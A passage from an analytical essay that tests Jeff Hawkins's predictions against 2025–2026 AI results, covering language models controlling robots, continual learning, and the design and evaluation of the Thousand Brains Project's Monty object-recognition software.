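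Results on physical robots are improving fast. XDOF, a robotics company, ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots. The average success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its robot control index, ahead of every system designed for robots, but adds that the language models are slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Google DeepMind makes its Gemini Robotics models by further training its general Gemini models to control robots.

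Hawkins deserves credit for predicting in 2021 that "robotics and AI will merge" and stop being separate fields, which he said had not yet happened. He reasoned that the algorithms controlling robots would be "the same algorithms we have in our brain". So far the merger has come mostly from the approach that Clay and colleagues argued against, in which a model learns from text and images first and gets a body afterwards.

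Robots that learn from people are not much closer to Hawkins's theory. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says that an operator steers a robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. He had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but one company's robots did both by vision alone, after more demonstrations. This is striking because Hawkins's theory began with what a fingertip expects to feel.

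The models are clumsiest where Hawkins would expect them to be, at controlling movement directly. On RoboColiseum, all four general models did worse than a specialised program at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, and lifted it properly only after a prompt told it to hold the handles. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers trained beforehand. A language model that leaves movement to a separate controller is quite different from the design in the Thousand Brains Theory, where every column handles both sensing and movement.

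Even so, claim 3 fails as Hawkins worded it. A network can learn a usable spatial model from other people's records, or from a random walk it did not take itself. He may still be right that moving is the quickest way to learn how objects respond to handling. The dishwasher results suggest that today's models lack some of that knowledge, but they do not show that more movement would supply it.

### Learning after training

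Hawkins's description of the technology was accurate on continual learning, and mostly still is. In a standard network, many skills share the same weights. If developers train the network on new material alone, the weights shift towards that material and older skills decay, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies also have practical reasons not to change a released model's weights, because they serve the same weights to many people and each change would require new safety tests.

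Two things largely substitute for lasting changes. One is context, the text and images a model has in front of it during a task. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Haiku had no instructions about line width and inferred it from the first couple of lines. This is a fast kind of learning, but it is lost when the context is gone. Context matters for robots too. With a record of its earlier actions, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts that RoboColiseum's researchers tried. Without the record, it succeeded in two, and in the others it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement.

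The other substitute is external memory, files that the model writes and later reads. Artificial Analysis kept only the notes and code that each model produced in its five practice attempts, and started every scored attempt with a fresh copy of them. Such files can hold a measurement or a working program. It is less clear whether they can hold a physical skill, such as how to tilt a plate into a rack, and the models that practised loading the dishwasher still could not load it.

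Researchers are also trying to update a model's weights without making it forget what it has already learned. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and retested it on older questions. Retraining all the weights cut its score on those questions by 89 percent, while updating only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts cut it by 11 percent. The selective update resembles Hawkins's account of how a neuron learns on one small stretch of a branch and leaves the rest intact, and it is probably the best support deep learning research has given his ideas about learning. It is still a research method, tested on question answering, and far from producing a model that keeps learning new skills for as long as it is in use.

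Claim 4 is therefore partly right. Hawkins was right that deep learning separates training from use, and seven years later the leading models still rely mostly on context and notes. He was wrong if he meant that a system must learn continually to do work that takes intelligence. GPT-6 Astra did not need to remember one physics calculation to solve the next. A person in a job does have to remember, and for that kind of work his 2019 criticism still holds. Clay and colleagues want a system with no clear line between learning and use, and they are trying to build it with their software, Monty.

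## The Thousand Brains Project and what its software can do

Monty is also the evidence for claim 5, Hawkins's 2021 estimate that the equivalent of cortical columns was at best a few years away. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12 - The Legend of Monty* dates the project's start to the same year.

### From Numenta to a nonprofit

In May 2024 the Gates Foundation committed $2,690,496 to the project over 24 months. According to its grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), the money was for a "scalable AI platform" based on Hawkins's theory, with affordable uses in global health in low- and middle-income countries "and beyond". Numenta described the grant as partial funding. That November, the company released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it, including for profit.

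In January 2025 the project became a separate nonprofit with Viviane Clay as executive director and seven full-time employees. Hawkins became its research adviser and a board member, and kept his seat on Numenta's board. Numenta pledged not to enforce its patents on the approach against anyone working on it, including the nonprofit.

Numenta stayed with deep learning. Its main product, NuPIC, runs large language models on ordinary processors, and the company advertised technology that makes transformers faster and cheaper. Hawkins said Numenta would improve deep learning while the nonprofit built "an entirely new form of AI". He expected deep learning to be replaced, but this arrangement left the work on its replacement to a very small group.

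The grant's term ended around May 2026. Neither the foundation nor the project seems to have announced a further grant, although the project hired another software engineer early that year.

### How Monty recognises an object

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe Monty's design and give the first measurements of its performance. Hawkins is one of the paper's five authors. The software, named after Mountcastle, has three kinds of component:

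- A sensor module takes raw data from one small patch of the world and reduces it to a description of a single point. In the experiments the patch was a zoomed-in camera image of 64 × 64 pixels, with depth.
- A learning module, the counterpart of a cortical column, stores models of objects and works out which object the sensor is on.
- The motor system moves the sensor.

The components exchange messages in one format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol. Every message contains a location and an orientation, and can also contain features such as colour. For a patch of surface, the orientation consists of the direction the surface faces and the directions in which it curves most and least. Since the format is the same for every sense, engineers can add a new kind of sensor without redesigning the learning modules.

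To learn a mug, a learning module sets up an empty three-dimensional coordinate space. As the sensor moves, the module subtracts the previous location from the current one to get a movement vector, rotates the vector to match the mug's axes, and adds it to the sensor's last position in the space. It stores a point there with the orientation and features the sensor found. The finished model is a set of these points. Storing a point takes one exposure and doesn't change the other points, which is why Monty learns quickly and forgets little.

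To recognise an object, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation R and a location x on the object, together with an evidence score. At the first contact, Monty creates hypotheses from the stored points of every object it knows. For each point it calculates which rotation would make the stored surface face the way the sensed surface does, so it can propose rotations that never occurred in training. When the sensor moves by a vector v, every hypothesis updates its location:

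x_new = x_old + R⁻¹v

R⁻¹ undoes the hypothesized rotation, converting a movement through the room into a movement over the object. The module then compares what it senses with the points stored near the new location. A surface with the expected orientation adds evidence and a badly mismatched one subtracts it, while colour and other such features can only add evidence. Monty stops when one hypothesis has more evidence than every other by a set margin. If none does within 500 steps, it gives its best guess.

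This example uses invented scores. Suppose Monty has stored models of a mug and a soup can, both upright, 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall, and that the mug's handle sticks out 3 cm. A good match adds 1 to a hypothesis's score, a partial match adds 0.5, and a mismatch subtracts 1. The margin is 1.5. The table shows three hypotheses, though the real program tracks thousands.

| Touch | What the sensor finds | Mug, handle on the right | Mug, handle on the left | Can |
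|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curved wall at the front, halfway up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | After moving 5 cm up, a thin rim | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After moving 7 cm right, 4 cm back and 5 cm down, a curved bar | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first touch fits every hypothesis. The second adds less evidence for the can because the can has a lid behind its rim. Under the first hypothesis, the third movement ends on the mug's handle, where the model has a curved bar. Under the second hypothesis, the mug is rotated by a half-turn, so R⁻¹ reverses the horizontal part of the movement, which then ends in empty space on the side away from the handle. On the can, the same movement ends 3 cm outside the wall. The first hypothesis now leads by 2, and Monty reports a mug with its handle on the right.

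Monty can also choose where to make its third touch. It lines up its models of the two most likely objects, finds the point on the more likely one that is farthest from any point on the other, and moves the sensor there. For a mug and a can, that point is on the handle. In the tests, this helped only slightly when the sensor already followed curved edges. Accuracy rose from 95.6 to 96.4 percent, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28.

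Several learning modules can vote by sharing their hypotheses. Before a module sends its hypotheses to another, it shifts each location by the distance and direction between their sensors. The receiving module then adds evidence to any of its own hypotheses that match. To match, hypotheses must place the sensors consistently on the mug as well as identify it as a mug. Adding modules cut the number of steps considerably and left accuracy about the same, as Hawkins's comparison of one finger with a whole hand would suggest.

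### The 2025 evaluation

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects from a standard robotics collection. Monty was trained on each object in 14 rotations, corresponding to the faces and corners of a cube. It then identified 98.6 percent of objects correctly at those same rotations, with the sensor taking new paths over them. At random new rotations, it identified 93.0 percent correctly, with a median error of 4.5 degrees in estimating their orientation.

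The researchers then made the task harder by using new rotations and adding noise to the sensor readings, including errors of about 2 mm in location. Accuracy was 88.1 percent, and it fell to 73.1 percent when they also replaced every colour reading with the same bright blue. So Monty relies mainly on shape, as people do, whereas image classifiers based on deep learning tend to rely on texture. The drop of 15 points means that colour was still helping Monty with quite a few objects.

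For comparison, the researchers trained vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to patches of an image. They restricted Monty to a fixed viewpoint so that neither system could look behind an object. After one view of each object, Monty was correct about 50 percent of the time and a transformer trained from scratch about 30 percent. Guessing would give 1.3 percent. The transformer needed 75 passes through the training images to reach 30 percent. With a single pass, as Monty had, it never did much better than chance.

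A transformer pretrained on 14 million other images matched Monty at naming objects, but not at judging their rotation. Monty was not especially good at rotation with little data either: after eight views of each object, it named 88 percent correctly, but its mean rotation error was 46 degrees.

The researchers did not let the transformers train on altered copies of the images, a common remedy for small datasets, because Monty had no equivalent. This made the comparison stricter on them, although the researchers did tune the transformers' settings extensively. The result is good evidence that a system with built-in three-dimensional geometry needs fewer examples to learn shapes, which was the strongest remaining argument for putting reference frames in by hand.

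### Forgetting and computation

In another test, both systems learned the 77 objects one at a time, without seeing earlier objects again. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as the number of similar objects grew, while the pretrained transformer showed severe catastrophic forgetting.

Monty's design nearly guarantees this result. It opens a new model for each object, so new learning overwrites little. Leadholm and colleagues reasonably reply that Monty ended with about 4 million stored parameters against the transformer's 86 million, and that an earlier model of theirs resisted forgetting even though its capacity was fixed. But the researchers protected the transformer from forgetting only lightly, by stopping its training on each new object once its training accuracy reached 90 percent. A stronger comparison would have used a transformer that kept its pretrained weights fixed and stored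 a few examples of each new object. The test supports Hawkins's criticism of ordinary training, but it doesn't show that reference frames are the only way to prevent forgetting.

Monty's training took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the pretrained transformer's. Nearly all of that gap comes from the pretraining, which showed the network 14 million images 90 times each, or 1.26 billion image presentations. Fine-tuning on the household objects took 77 × 14 × 25, or about 27,000. If each presentation took the same amount of computation, fine-tuning alone used roughly 11,000 times as much as Monty's training. That is probably the fairer comparison for someone who can download a pretrained network and wants to teach it 77 objects.

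The Thousand Brains Project announced in its *Major Milestone Alert* that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". Leadholm and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, writing that they were not trying to prove Monty superior to all learning systems.

### What the tests left out

Each object appeared alone, and the simulator gave Monty exact depth. When Monty chose a place to inspect, the simulator moved the sensor straight there, which a robot arm could not do. The researchers also supplied each object's name and rotation during training. Monty can learn without these labels, and the Thousand Brains Project's *Capabilities of the System* lists unsupervised learning as something it already does "to a certain extent", but the 2025 evaluation did not measure this ability.

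Another difficulty is that Monty grows with each object it learns. It uses four million parameters for 77 objects, or about 52,000 per object. At that rate, it would outgrow the 86-million-parameter transformer at around 1,650 objects. The computation needed for recognition also rises in proportion to the number of known objects. Leadholm and colleagues hope to slow this growth by merging models and reusing parts, so that a hundred mugs with different logos would not need a hundred complete models.

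None of the objects moved or changed shape, and Monty only observed them. But Hawkins's definition of a world model includes how things behave. A model that stores only the arrangement of a stapler's surfaces cannot represent how the stapler opens.

Finally, the evaluation compared Monty with an image classifier and included no task that would allow a comparison with a language model. Monty's win over a vision transformer at learning cups from a few views is reasonable support for Hawkins's 2019 criticism of deep learning, but it has little bearing on what he later said about chatbots.

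### The project in 2026

The team has been working on the gaps, mostly through prototypes. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04 - Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* reports 197 merged code changes in the first quarter of 2026, a working prototype that connects Monty to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and improvements to its models of compositional objects (objects made of other objects).

The project's standard example of a compositional object is a mug with a logo. Monty should learn the mug and the logo separately and then represent the logo at a location on the mug, so that it could recognise the same logo on a bowl. The team has built a first dataset for this. The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* proposes harder cases, such as a logo with a bend in it and dinner tables laid in different arrangements. In a January discussion of how to demonstrate compositional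 models, the team was still considering whether to write a paper on the subject or spend the time on further development.

To model objects that change, the Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* proposes giving each learning module a second reference frame, which would store changes at locations instead of fixed features. The same movements would update both frames, but each would attach to the world independently, so Monty could learn a hinge's motion on a stapler and recognise it on a lid. The model would also include the order and timing of the changes. According to the document, the project has implemented only the frame for fixed features.

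Work with real sensors has centred on a robot hackathon in 2025 and on ultrasound. Ultrasound suits both the foundation's interest in global health and a system built around a moving probe. The team finished its public ultrasound code in early 2026, but the code is a long way from a medical tool. General models from the large AI companies were already controlling physical robots, though clumsily.

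The project has attracted modest outside interest. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01 - Community Shout-Outs* thanks volunteers for code, a live viewer and a test of whether Monty recognises rotated handwritten characters. *NeuroHex* (2026) presents a hexagonal coordinate system inspired by Hawkins's theory but does not build on Monty.

Bose (2026) makes the most direct outside proposal in *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*. Bose objects that Monty does not use the order in which a sensor detects an object's features, and suggests replacing its lists of numbers with bursts of simulated nerve impulses, in which the most strongly activated neuron fires first. In a synthetic test with objects that had the same features in different arrangements, this method was right every time, while a method that only accumulated features scored 51.2 percent, about chance.

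That reveals at most a small flaw in Monty. Monty stores where each feature lies, so it should be able to tell such objects apart. A mug traced backwards is also still the same mug. Order might matter more for behaviours, since opening and closing are different events. Bose left a test on the household objects for later.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Application Criteria* warns that its Monty software is "still a research project" whose programming interface could change at any time.

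### The 2021 timetable

Hawkins was right on the narrow reading of claim 5. He spoke of building the equivalent of cortical columns, and about four years later his colleagues published tests of a system that learns objects by moving a sensor, stores them in reference frames and reaches agreement by voting.

The word "equivalent" applies only loosely. Monty's reference frames use ordinary x, y and z axes instead of grid cells, and it stores coordinates where a brain has neurons. It therefore has none of the predictive neurons that Hawkins told Fridman he thought intelligence required. If Monty counts as a success for his theory, those neurons were less essential than he said in 2019. A defender can answer that Monty copies what a column does but not how its cells do it. That is a sensible way to build a machine, but it means giving up part of Hawkins's earlier argument.

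On the broad reading, which is closer to Fridman's question about common sense, the timetable has failed. By the spring of 2026 the project was still working on categories of objects, states such as open and closed, and using models to achieve goals in the world. *Capabilities of the System* lists language, abstract concepts and modelling other minds among the things Monty "should eventually" do. Nothing suggests that these could arrive by the end of 2026.

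The project's small size partly excuses its pace. A handful of people with a few million dollars could hardly keep up with companies that spend billions, and Hawkins did say "optimistically". But more staff might not solve the hard part. Every message in Monty needs a location and an orientation. A depth camera supplies both for a cup, but no sensor supplies them for a sentence or for democracy, and the project hasn't yet shown where they would come from. The boldest part of Hawkins's theory is the claim that one mechanism handles both cups and ideas, and five years of work on Monty have not yet tested it.
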